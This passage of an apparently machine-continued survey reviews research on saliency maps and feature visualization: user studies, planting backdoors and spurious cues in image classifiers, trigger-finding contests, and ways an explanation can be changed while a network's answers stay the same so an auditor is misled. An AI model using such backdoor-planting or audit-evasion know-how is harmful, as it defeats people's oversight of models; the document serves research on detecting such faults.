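| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

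Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy on huskies and wolves by 21 percentage points, the largest benefit in any of these experiments. A blurry highlight over the snow is enough to reveal the classifier's rule, which anyone can then apply to a new picture. The leaf pictures had no misleading background, but most maps still raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points, probably because participants had not known where to look. The control maps gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from information about the classifier.

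No method helped people predict the classifier's answers for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the classifier finds its evidence but not which features it uses there. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still has to work out whether their length, shape or color matters. To test this, they automatically measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes look. The maps helped less when the regions looked more similar, and the fox regions were highly similar with every method. This fits the explanation, but the three pairs of classes also differ in the classifier, the pictures and what people already knew, so similarity may not be the only cause.

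The cats and horses in the earlier experiment were also familiar animals, and a map that marks a horse's legs shows people little they would not have guessed. Maps seem to help most with prediction when they highlight something people had overlooked and can recognize again.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label, the network's confidence, a short definition of the class and three random photographs from that class. Some people also saw a Grad-CAM map or one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw a map from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw nearest neighbors, the three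 training photographs of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being judged.

About half of the participants judged labels from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the rest judged dog breeds.

| Additional help | All classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
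| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Across all classes, people were significantly more accurate with nearest neighbors than with Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. Natural examples had a similar advantage over feature visualizations in the basic two-choice task. A photograph of the labeled class gives people something to compare the image with, whereas the maps often marked the main object whether or not the label was right. For dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with nearest neighbors or Extremal Perturbation than with no additional help. Laypeople could not tell similar breeds apart, so the neighbors often made a wrong label look convincing.

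These percentages depend on the mix of pictures. The researchers used equal numbers of correct labels, ordinary errors and adversarial examples, so a third of the labels were right. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dog breeds.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw nearest neighbors were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. This agrees with the main result, but the difference is less than two standard errors even if all 330 answers are treated as independent.

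Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, reduced the influence of people's own knowledge by hiding the class names. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, on bird species and on ImageNet. In one task, a person saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If a classifier is right in a share $r$ of cases, people with these habits judge correctly in a share

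$$0.724\,r + 0.328\,(1-r)$$

People's accuracy is 53% when half of the classifier's predictions are right. When 90% are right, their accuracy is 68%, far less than the 90% they would get by accepting every prediction.

In Kim and colleagues' main task, people saw maps for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly and 26.4% when it had not. Guessing would give 25%. On ImageNet, they scored 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps for a correct class may look more coherent, which would help people confirm a right answer, but the maps barely helped these participants find the right class when the classifier was wrong.

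Other participants' answers help to explain this. When asked which class the classifier had chosen for the misidentified birds, they identified it 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate for the correct class. The maps carried information about the classifier's choice, but people can mistake an accurate account of how a classifier reached a wrong answer for evidence that the answer is right.

### Doing the job with the classifier's advice

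Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also used their participants' decisions to measure how well person and classifier performed together. They left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The classifier alone, using a cutoff on its confidence, correctly accepted or rejected labels 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the confidence were correct 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a map were correct about 87% to 89% of the time.

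This is a benefit for a joint task, but the prominent-object map produced a similar gain without using the classifier. The maps may therefore have helped people look at the right part of the photograph without giving them any information about the network. On dog breeds, people shown maps or only the classifier's confidence did worse than the classifier alone (81.1%), and only those shown nearest neighbors did better (82.9%).

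In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether the quality of a map matters when people use a model's advice. They ran a randomized trial in which 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs. Everyone who received advice saw predictions from the same model, and some also saw a good, spurious or random map. The good maps came from applying Integrated Gradients to that model and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. The spurious maps came from another model, trained on pictures whose background brightness revealed the person's age. The random maps marked blobs near the border of the picture.

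| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but adding any of the three maps did not significantly change their error. The maps ranked in the order one would expect if their quality mattered, though the trial may have been too small to confirm this. With about 83 people per condition, it had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could easily have missed the 0.4-year difference between the good map and no map. If the good maps do help, they help no more than some simple changes to the presentation. People's average error was also 8.0 years when the model was introduced as a fallible teammate named Pat.

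Neither spurious nor random saliency maps significantly reduced people's trust in the model, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close each age guess was to the model's prediction. People rated the good maps 5.4 out of 7 for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable, and the random maps 4.7. One participant noticed that the system did a poor job of recognizing faces but followed it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

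Maps without predictions had small, nonsignificant effects. But when the researchers summarized the maps in words, telling people to look at the area around the eyes and at lines on the face, the average error fell by 1.2 years compared with no advice. The prediction alone lowered it by 1.8 years. People may find it easier to use a general rule than to work one out from many maps.

### Why automatic scores say little about usefulness

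Researchers usually compare saliency methods with automatic scores, which are cheaper than experiments with people. Some of these scores measure localization, or how well a map covers the object inside a hand-drawn box. In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen's experiment, the correlation between three localization scores and people's accuracy was 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM across all classes. It was between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of pictures. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. However, only about two people judged each picture with each kind of map, so the average accuracy per picture was noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Kim and colleagues also found a correlation near zero between localization and people's confidence in a prediction.

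A saliency map can be faithful to a classifier and still score badly on localization, which measures how well the map picks out the object in the image. A faithful map of the husky classifier scores badly because it marks the snow, yet it was the map that helped people most.

Colin and colleagues tested a faithfulness score called Deletion, which works much like Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. Across their methods and tasks, the score was only weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this score. Six methods per task are too few to show that faithfulness makes maps less useful.

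A saliency map's deletion score can reasonably differ from its usefulness to people, because deletion tests whether the marked pixels matter for one picture, while a person has to form a rule and apply it to another. On the huskies and wolves, Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps, measured by their compressed file size, were more useful.

BagNet, another system in Kim and colleagues' studies, shows that people can fail to predict a classifier's choice even from faithful maps. It makes a map of the evidence for every class, adds up each map and chooses the class with the highest sum, so the maps are part of the computation and need no separate test of faithfulness. People had to find the map with the most evidence among four. For birds, they identified BagNet's choice 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the four maps looked too similar.

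Unlike these comparisons, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed faithfulness while keeping everything else the same. It tested 200 people with a simulated classifier of time series, which are curves of values over time. The researchers had defined the classifier's rule themselves, so they could set the highlighted stretch of a curve to overlap 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part that mattered. Each participant saw only one level of overlap, practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

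People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. Their accuracy did not drop further from 70% to 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Correctness therefore matters, but a method that gains a few points on a faithfulness score may not help its users. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used, so accurate prediction is not proof of understanding. Baer and colleagues chose curves so that people could not rely on their knowledge of objects, and the size of the effect may differ for photographs.

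### Reviews, specialists and medical images

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments on saliency maps. The maps improved people's performance in some, but commonly had no effect or even made it worse. They helped more often when the task was about the classifier, such as predicting its answers, than when people had to judge the picture itself. In tasks about the classifier, maps usually helped only where the classifier was wrong, as may have happened with the cats and horses. In tasks about the picture, they usually helped only where the classifier was right, which is where people need help least. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference. Müller set no minimum standard for the quality of the experiments, so the review is better evidence that results vary than of the size of the typical benefit.

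*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) explains a model's answers through named concepts and lets users correct them. Experts in the study reached 75% accuracy without saliency maps and 81.7% with them. The paper concludes that the maps aid decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even in a one-tailed test, which looks only for improvement (p = 0.09).

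Medical specialists might benefit more from a map because they know what a suspicious region should look like. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and they read about 25% faster. But no group read the scans twice without maps, so practice and a second look could explain part or all of the gain.

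*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a better comparison for diabetic eye disease. Six ophthalmologists graded images on their own, with the model's answer and confidence, and with boxes around the regions that counted most toward the answer. Comparing the second and third conditions can separate the effect of the boxes from that of the model's answer and confidence. However, three of the six ophthalmologists also co-wrote the paper, and the researchers had not calculated how many they needed.

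The strongest medical result is from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on the two diagnoses, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that gave explanations than with one that did not. The explanations were detailed and specific to dermatology, so the gain is not evidence for saliency maps alone. They may have shown what the system detected in a region, which the saliency maps for the foxes did not.

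*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations also increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Greater trust is an improvement only if people trust the system's right answers more than its wrong ones, and in the age experiment people trusted the model about as much with random maps as with real ones.

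## Looking for planted faults with saliency maps and visualizations

In Colin and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the answers of a classifier that relied on the background. Researchers test whether saliency maps and visualizations can reveal faults more generally by planting faults in networks, confirming that the networks have learned them, and looking for signs of them in the maps or visualizations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets for such tests.

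The methods have done best when an engineer already has a picture that contains the cue or trigger. They miss many faults when the engineer has only ordinary pictures.

### Planting the fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's weights, or the pictures the model receives after training. To plant a fault in the training data, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network gave the matching label for 97% of test pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds.

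In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three spurious cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added each cue to the training pictures of one class, using datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To measure a network's reliance on a cue, they took pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

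This check is necessary because a network may not learn a cue in its training data, in which case a map that doesn't show the cue is correct. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), for example, the classifiers learned only four of the five planted cues. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to study how common a cue must be before a network relies on it. The method varies the share of training pictures of dogs that have a colored patch, from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and checks whether the network classifies a ship with the patch as a dog.

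### Maps of pictures that contain the cue

The simplest test is to make a saliency map of a picture that contains the cue. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad. When they weighted the ideal map by each method's map of the background without the animal, every method scored at least 0.78. They concluded that saliency maps can reveal a spurious background.

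Random noise scored almost zero in this comparison, but a normal network's map of the same picture is a stricter baseline, which Adebayo and colleagues included in 2022. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that marks only the hospital tag.

| Pictures and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
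| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, and for dogs the normal network's gradient maps resembled it more closely than the faulty network's did. An engineer who sees a bright tag in a map therefore can't conclude that the network relies on the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the highest score in every row, which fits its tendency to redraw the edges in a picture whatever the network has learned. Some of the similarity may also come from the large dark areas these maps share with the ideal map.

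None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A map can mark the background but can't show that the blur is what matters. The maps of the foxes likewise marked regions without showing which feature mattered.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used an even simpler baseline, an edge detector that has no access to the network. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, with triggers that included small pictures, such as a smiley emoji, pasted into photographs. They then used 16 saliency methods to make maps of 100 photographs containing these triggers, and computed the correlation between each map and the trigger's true position.

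Only occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten were not. Casper and colleagues made the test easier than real debugging by using photographs that contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

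The correlation can be low for a map made of scattered pixels even when they are in the right place. A 64-by-64-pixel trigger covers about 8% of a 224-by-224 picture. A map that marked a random quarter of the trigger's pixels and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the trigger's true position, though a viewer would see at once where to look. The edge detector also marks only some of the trigger's pixels, so it is still a fair baseline for gradient maps. Comparing gradient maps with occlusion maps is less fair, because occlusion maps mark whole blocks.

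Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect that a network relies on a visible cue to take a picture containing the cue and make the saliency map for the class associated with that cue. But engineers who can add the cue to pictures can also repeat the researchers' own check and count how many of the network's predictions change, which measures reliance directly, without a map.

### Telling a faulty network from normal ones

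An engineer who suspects nothing in particular might still notice that a network's maps look unusual. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether five methods make this possible. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with the same settings and different random seeds, to see how much the pictures vary when nothing is wrong. They compared these references with 24 anomalous ResNet-50 networks from seven families:

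- Randomized smoothing (3 networks), with random noise added to the training pictures.
- Adversarial training (6), which makes a network resist adversarial examples.
- Shape bias (1), with training pictures repainted in other styles so that texture is less useful.
- Spurious cues (4), with the number of the correct class printed in a corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training pictures.
- Backdoors (6).
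- A missing class (3), with no training pictures of backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels.
- Blurred faces (1), with the faces in the training pictures made unrecognizable.

Denain and Steinhardt call the faults in the first three families stark, because these faults usually lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The others are subtle and mostly affect particular kinds of pictures.

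Four of the methods were saliency methods: Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The other was Caricatures, a form of feature visualization that shows how a whole layer responds to a photograph. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for the photograph $x$, its caricature is

$$\arg\max_{x'} \; f_\ell(x') \cdot f_\ell(x)$$

The search favors pictures that activate the layer in the same pattern as the photograph but more strongly, so the result exaggerates whatever the layer responded to. Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures for seven layers and averaged their scores.

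To measure how unusual a picture is, they used LPIPS, a distance that compares two pictures by the activations they produce in another trained network and that agrees well with people's judgments of similarity. Let $z$ be the map or caricature from the network under test, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ those from the $n = 12$ references for the same photograph, and $d$ the distance. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

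The score is the average distance from the tested network's picture to the references' pictures, divided by the average distance among the references' pictures. If these distances are 0.42 and 0.35, the score is $0.42/0.35 = 1.2$, so the tested network's picture is on average 20% further from the references' pictures than they are from one another.

Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than every reference's. Another normal network would meet this criterion by chance about one time in 13, so a single detection is weak evidence.

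Every method detected all the networks with randomized smoothing and the one with shape bias. They also detected the adversarially trained networks, except that Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM missed the one with the mildest training. But most of these networks would also fail an ordinary accuracy test. The one with shape bias, for example, classifies only 60% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly. Detecting the subtle faults would be more useful, but the methods did much worse at that.

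| Method | Backdoors | Spurious cues | Missing class | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 67% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 17% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Caricatures | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Integrated Gradients detected all four spurious cues but only one of the six backdoors, while Caricatures detected all six backdoors but only one of the four spurious cues. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect would need both methods, and would still miss the networks with a missing class or blurred faces.

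The percentages come from few networks, and some depend on the distance measure. When Denain and Steinhardt computed LPIPS with two other networks, Integrated Gradients still caught all the spurious cues. But Guided Backpropagation, which had caught four backdoored networks, caught one with one of these LPIPS networks and five with the other. The change also produced a few detections of a missing class. The finding that subtle faults often escape detection is therefore firmer than the ranking of the methods.

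Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so a failure is more informative than a success. The normal networks used for comparison differ only in their random seeds, and three of the six backdoors were present in 30% to 50% of the training pictures, far more than a careful attacker would use. An auditor of a large new model also usually won't have the set of normal networks that their approach needs.

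Some faults may leave few traces because they hardly change what a network learns. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that a network trained without backpacks still learns nearly the same features, since other classes need them too. Wrong labels may be similar. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in their bird-and-dog data. They compared the map of a mislabeled training picture with the map of the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps gave little sign of the wrong label.

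The researchers had more success with influence functions, which estimate how much each training picture affects a model's answer. They ranked the training pictures by how much each one affected the model's answer for that same picture, and on average had to check 11% of the set to find a mislabeled one. The trial used only 50 examples, and they called for more tests.

Maps can also look normal when a network receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST to a network trained on handwritten digits, and compared its gradient maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The SSIM was 0.70, but the rank correlation was 0.001. The two networks' maps would look much alike, even though they ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

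### Finding the pictures that trigger the fault

Denain and Steinhardt used ordinary photographs in their detection test. They also tested whether the anomaly score separates photographs on which a faulty network behaves abnormally from those on which it behaves normally. For each fault, they scored 40 photographs of each kind and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random photograph of the first kind scores higher than a random one of the second. With 80 photographs, an AUROC between 40% and 60% is indistinguishable from guessing.

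For the backdoored networks, the abnormal photographs contained the trigger, and all four saliency methods scored between 94% and 100%, including Integrated Gradients, which had detected only one of these networks from ordinary photographs. A backdoored network behaves almost normally until the trigger appears, so saliency maps of ordinary photographs show little sign of the backdoor.

The high scores are less useful than they look, because an auditor can get them only with a photograph that contains the trigger. If she also has a normal network, she can see the problem without a map by comparing the two networks' outputs on that photograph. A map could still help her find the trigger within the photograph. Denain and Steinhardt read the results of Casper and colleagues as showing that most saliency methods mark roughly the right place, even though they don't beat the edge detector.

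Caricatures had identified all six backdoored networks but were much worse at identifying the photographs with triggers. Caricatures from the last of the seven layers scored between 69% and 93%, while those from the earliest layer did no better than chance. A backdoor can therefore slightly change a layer's responses to all photographs without making its responses to triggered photographs stand out.

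For spurious cues, Integrated Gradients scored 77% to 85% when up to half of the training pictures had the printed number, but only 42% when all of them did. Denain and Steinhardt found this surprising. One possible reason is that a network trained only on pictures with a number also behaves abnormally on ordinary photographs, so the two groups no longer differ much. For the missing classes, only Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM scored above 70%, and only for the Welsh springer spaniel. Across all faults and methods, 54% of the scores were between 40% and 60%.

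### Cues that the engineer doesn't know about

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of a network that relied on the hospital tag with those of a normal network. They used only pictures without the tag, to imitate an engineer who has never heard of it. If the two networks' maps are alike, she can't tell from them that one relies on the tag. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. They concluded that the methods can't reliably reveal a cue the user doesn't know about.

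The scores support this conclusion for Guided Backpropagation but are hard to interpret for the other three methods. By the researchers' rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so these methods' maps did differ. Whether that difference indicates a fault depends on how much the maps of two normal networks differ. If their SSIM is also about 0.4, the engineer learns nothing, but if it is 0.8, the faulty network is distinguishable. Denain and Steinhardt used 12 reference networks for this comparison, and Integrated Gradients did detect all four spurious-cue networks from ordinary photographs.

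*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It compares explanations from networks with and without a spurious cue, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. However, an unusual map shows only that something may be wrong, and the engineer still has to work out what.

A small demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows when a planted fault might be easy to find with saliency maps. Every training picture of a car had a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner. On test pictures with the marker, the brightest point of the map was on the marker 96% of the time for the plain gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without it, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the plain gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. Someone who saw many maps highlight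 an empty corner would probably become suspicious. But this depends on the cue always being in the same place, and a tag or trigger that moves around would leave no such pattern.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* applies a similar approach to sounds, looking for concepts that recur across many explanations. It clearly identified three of the four cues the classifiers had learned and raised no false alarms. For the fourth cue, wind, it found only a vague "continuous sound". *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups saliency maps of images to find recurring regions, but it starts from sensitive attributes the auditor already knows.

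### What people decide when they see the maps

These comparisons leave out the engineer's judgment. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, a classifier's answers and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

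The normal network had median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, while the network that relied on backgrounds had 2, 2 and 3. Most participants who rated the background-reliant network said that the map had not highlighted the part they expected, so the maps seem to have raised some doubts, although some people still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected the other faulty networks, including one trained on mislabeled data and one whose last layer had random weights, but mainly because the answers were visibly wrong. People who know dog breeds can spot a wrong answer without a map, and the researchers caution that the result might differ for a task in which people have no expertise.

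All participants in that study saw maps, but the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants and a control group that saw only the network's answers. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. They tested SmoothGrad, influence functions, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a user-defined concept. The table gives the median ratings.

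| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their median rating of the spurious network from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a faulty network from reaching a hospital. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the normal network, so they may only have made people more cautious. Participants rejected the spurious network only when they had both the warning and TCAV, which can name the cue and give it a score. With a SmoothGrad map, they had to interpret the bright pixels themselves.

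### Synthesizing the trigger

If an attacker chose the trigger, it probably doesn't appear in any of the engineer's pictures, so no saliency map of those pictures can mark it. Feature visualization avoids this problem because it builds a picture from scratch. Casper and colleagues tested this advantage in 2023 with 12 triggers planted in a ResNet-50. Four were small pasted pictures, and four were styles, such as an elephant-skin texture applied to a whole photograph. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which makes the network classify the picture as a cicada.

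Nine methods synthesized or searched for pictures that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people saw ten of these pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about $(0.49 - 0.125)/0.875 \approx 42\%$ of cases. An engineer would do worse, because she would have no list of options to choose from.

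Feature visualizations made with the Fourier parameterization, which Olah and colleagues had used, were among the least helpful. Visualizations of the output unit were among the best when they were parameterized by a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. Visualizations of the internal units that contributed most to the class helped less than those of the output unit.

Visualizing the "cicada" output may not reveal the fork trigger, because cicadas also activate this output and the optimization may simply produce a cicada. The most successful methods instead searched for a patch that makes the network classify photographs of other things as "cicada" when pasted into them. No method helped people find the style triggers. Participants did best overall when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the advantage over the best single method was not statistically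 significant.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up contest in which researchers tried to beat the 49% and identify four more triggers that the organizers had kept secret. A team led by Yun set a new record with an improved patch generator. In two of the five entries, Yun's team and Nicolson identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Tagade and Rumbelow, whose method was closest to ordinary feature visualization, identified three. They had changed what the method maximizes because, with the usual objective, stronger features of the class tended to hide the trigger.

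Nicolson's entry measured how sensitive the network was to a long list of words, and looked for words to which a normal ImageNet network was less sensitive. It did not produce pictures. Yun's team also compared the backdoored network with a normal one, so the two best entries both needed a normal network, as Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score does. After the contest, Casper and colleagues judged that pasted pictures and natural objects can be found, but that styles are still hard to find.

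Similar contests now cover other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists TrojAI, a series of 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024 whose models included image classifiers and language models. It also describes a 2025 contest in which teams had to reconstruct triggers hidden in models that forecast time series.

Planted triggers may be easier to find than ordinary faults, because networks tend to learn them very strongly. Casper and colleagues therefore also searched an ordinary ResNet-18 for faults that nobody had planted. Their program, SNAFUE, synthesizes patches that fool the network, then searches for pieces of real photographs that produce similar activations. They found, for example, that a picture of a cat can make the network label an envelope a carton.

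SNAFUE worked best between classes that the network already tended to confuse. It selected ten natural patches for each of 5,000 pairs of such classes. In about 19% of the pairs, the best patch fooled the network on at least half of the test photographs. The researchers then tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects, because such a mistake might cause a car's vision system to miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural patches fooled the network on at least half of the photographs.

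## Changing the explanation while the model's behaviour stays the same

The researchers who planted faults did nothing to hide them from the saliency maps and visualizations, but a developer facing an audit may want to. Since 2017, several groups have shown that an explanation can change almost completely while the network keeps giving the same answers. Some altered the input image, and others altered the network.

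An explanation can change while the network's answers stay the same for two reasons, and either can mislead an auditor. The method may respond to something that has no effect on the answers, which is a flaw in the method. Or the network's sensitivity to its input may have changed even though its answers haven't, in which case the new explanation is as accurate as the old one.

### A shift that the network cancels out

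Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first receives pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black is −1 and white is 0. The constants in the second network's first layer cancel this shift, and its other weights are the same as the first network's. Both networks therefore give the same outputs for every digit and are 98.3% accurate.

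A network with one pixel shows what happens to the maps. Suppose it doubles the pixel's value, and the pixel is white. In the first coding the score is $2 \times 1 = 2$. In the second it is $2 \times 0 + 2 = 2$, because the network adds 2 to make up for the shift. The methods then return the following values:

| Method | White is 1 | White is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
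| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

In the experiment on digits, the maps from the gradient and Guided Backpropagation were again identical for the two networks, while those from gradient times input changed. The maps from Integrated Gradients changed when the baseline was zero for both networks, but not when it was a black image, which is coded as 0 for one network and −1 for the other. SmoothGrad's maps changed if those of the method it averaged did, and otherwise stayed the same.

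The shift can also be a picture instead of a single number. Kindermans and colleagues added the same hand-drawn cat to every input and again had the network cancel it. A cat then appeared in the explanation of a digit under gradient times input and under Integrated Gradients, even with the black baseline. Of the attribution methods they compared, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the statistics of the data, gave the same map as before.

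For Integrated Gradients, the problem is mostly the baseline. Zero means black in one coding and white in the other, so the method compares the picture with a different reference image in each. If the baseline goes through the same preprocessing as the picture, the difference between them stays the same and so does the map, even when the shift is an image of a cat. Kindermans and colleagues also suggest normalizing the data to undo the shift, but they warn that this would not protect against every transformation. This kind of error can happen by accident, since engineers routinely shift and rescale pixel values. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is reliable, because Guided Backpropagation passed although its maps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

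### Why close outputs don't force close gradients

In that experiment the gradient itself stayed the same. It can also change a great deal when the outputs hardly change. Suppose that two networks take a single pixel $x$ as input and that their scores differ by

$$h(x) = 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad h'(x) = 10\cos(1000x)$$

The two networks' scores never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by up to 10. If the first network's score is $x$, its slope is 1 everywhere, while the second network's slope varies between −9 and 11. At some pixel values, the second network's gradient map would show strong evidence against the class where the first network's map shows weak evidence for it.

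The second network also shows how a small change to a picture can change the map. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.00314$, its slope falls from 11 to −9, while its score rises by only about 0.003.

The slopes have to stay close only if they can't change too quickly. Suppose that $h$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, and that its second derivative is never larger than $M$. If $h$ has slope $s$ at some point, the slope needs a distance of at least $|s|/M$ to fall to zero on either side. Across that stretch $h$ changes by at least $s^2/M$. It cannot change by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total, so

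$$|s| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$$

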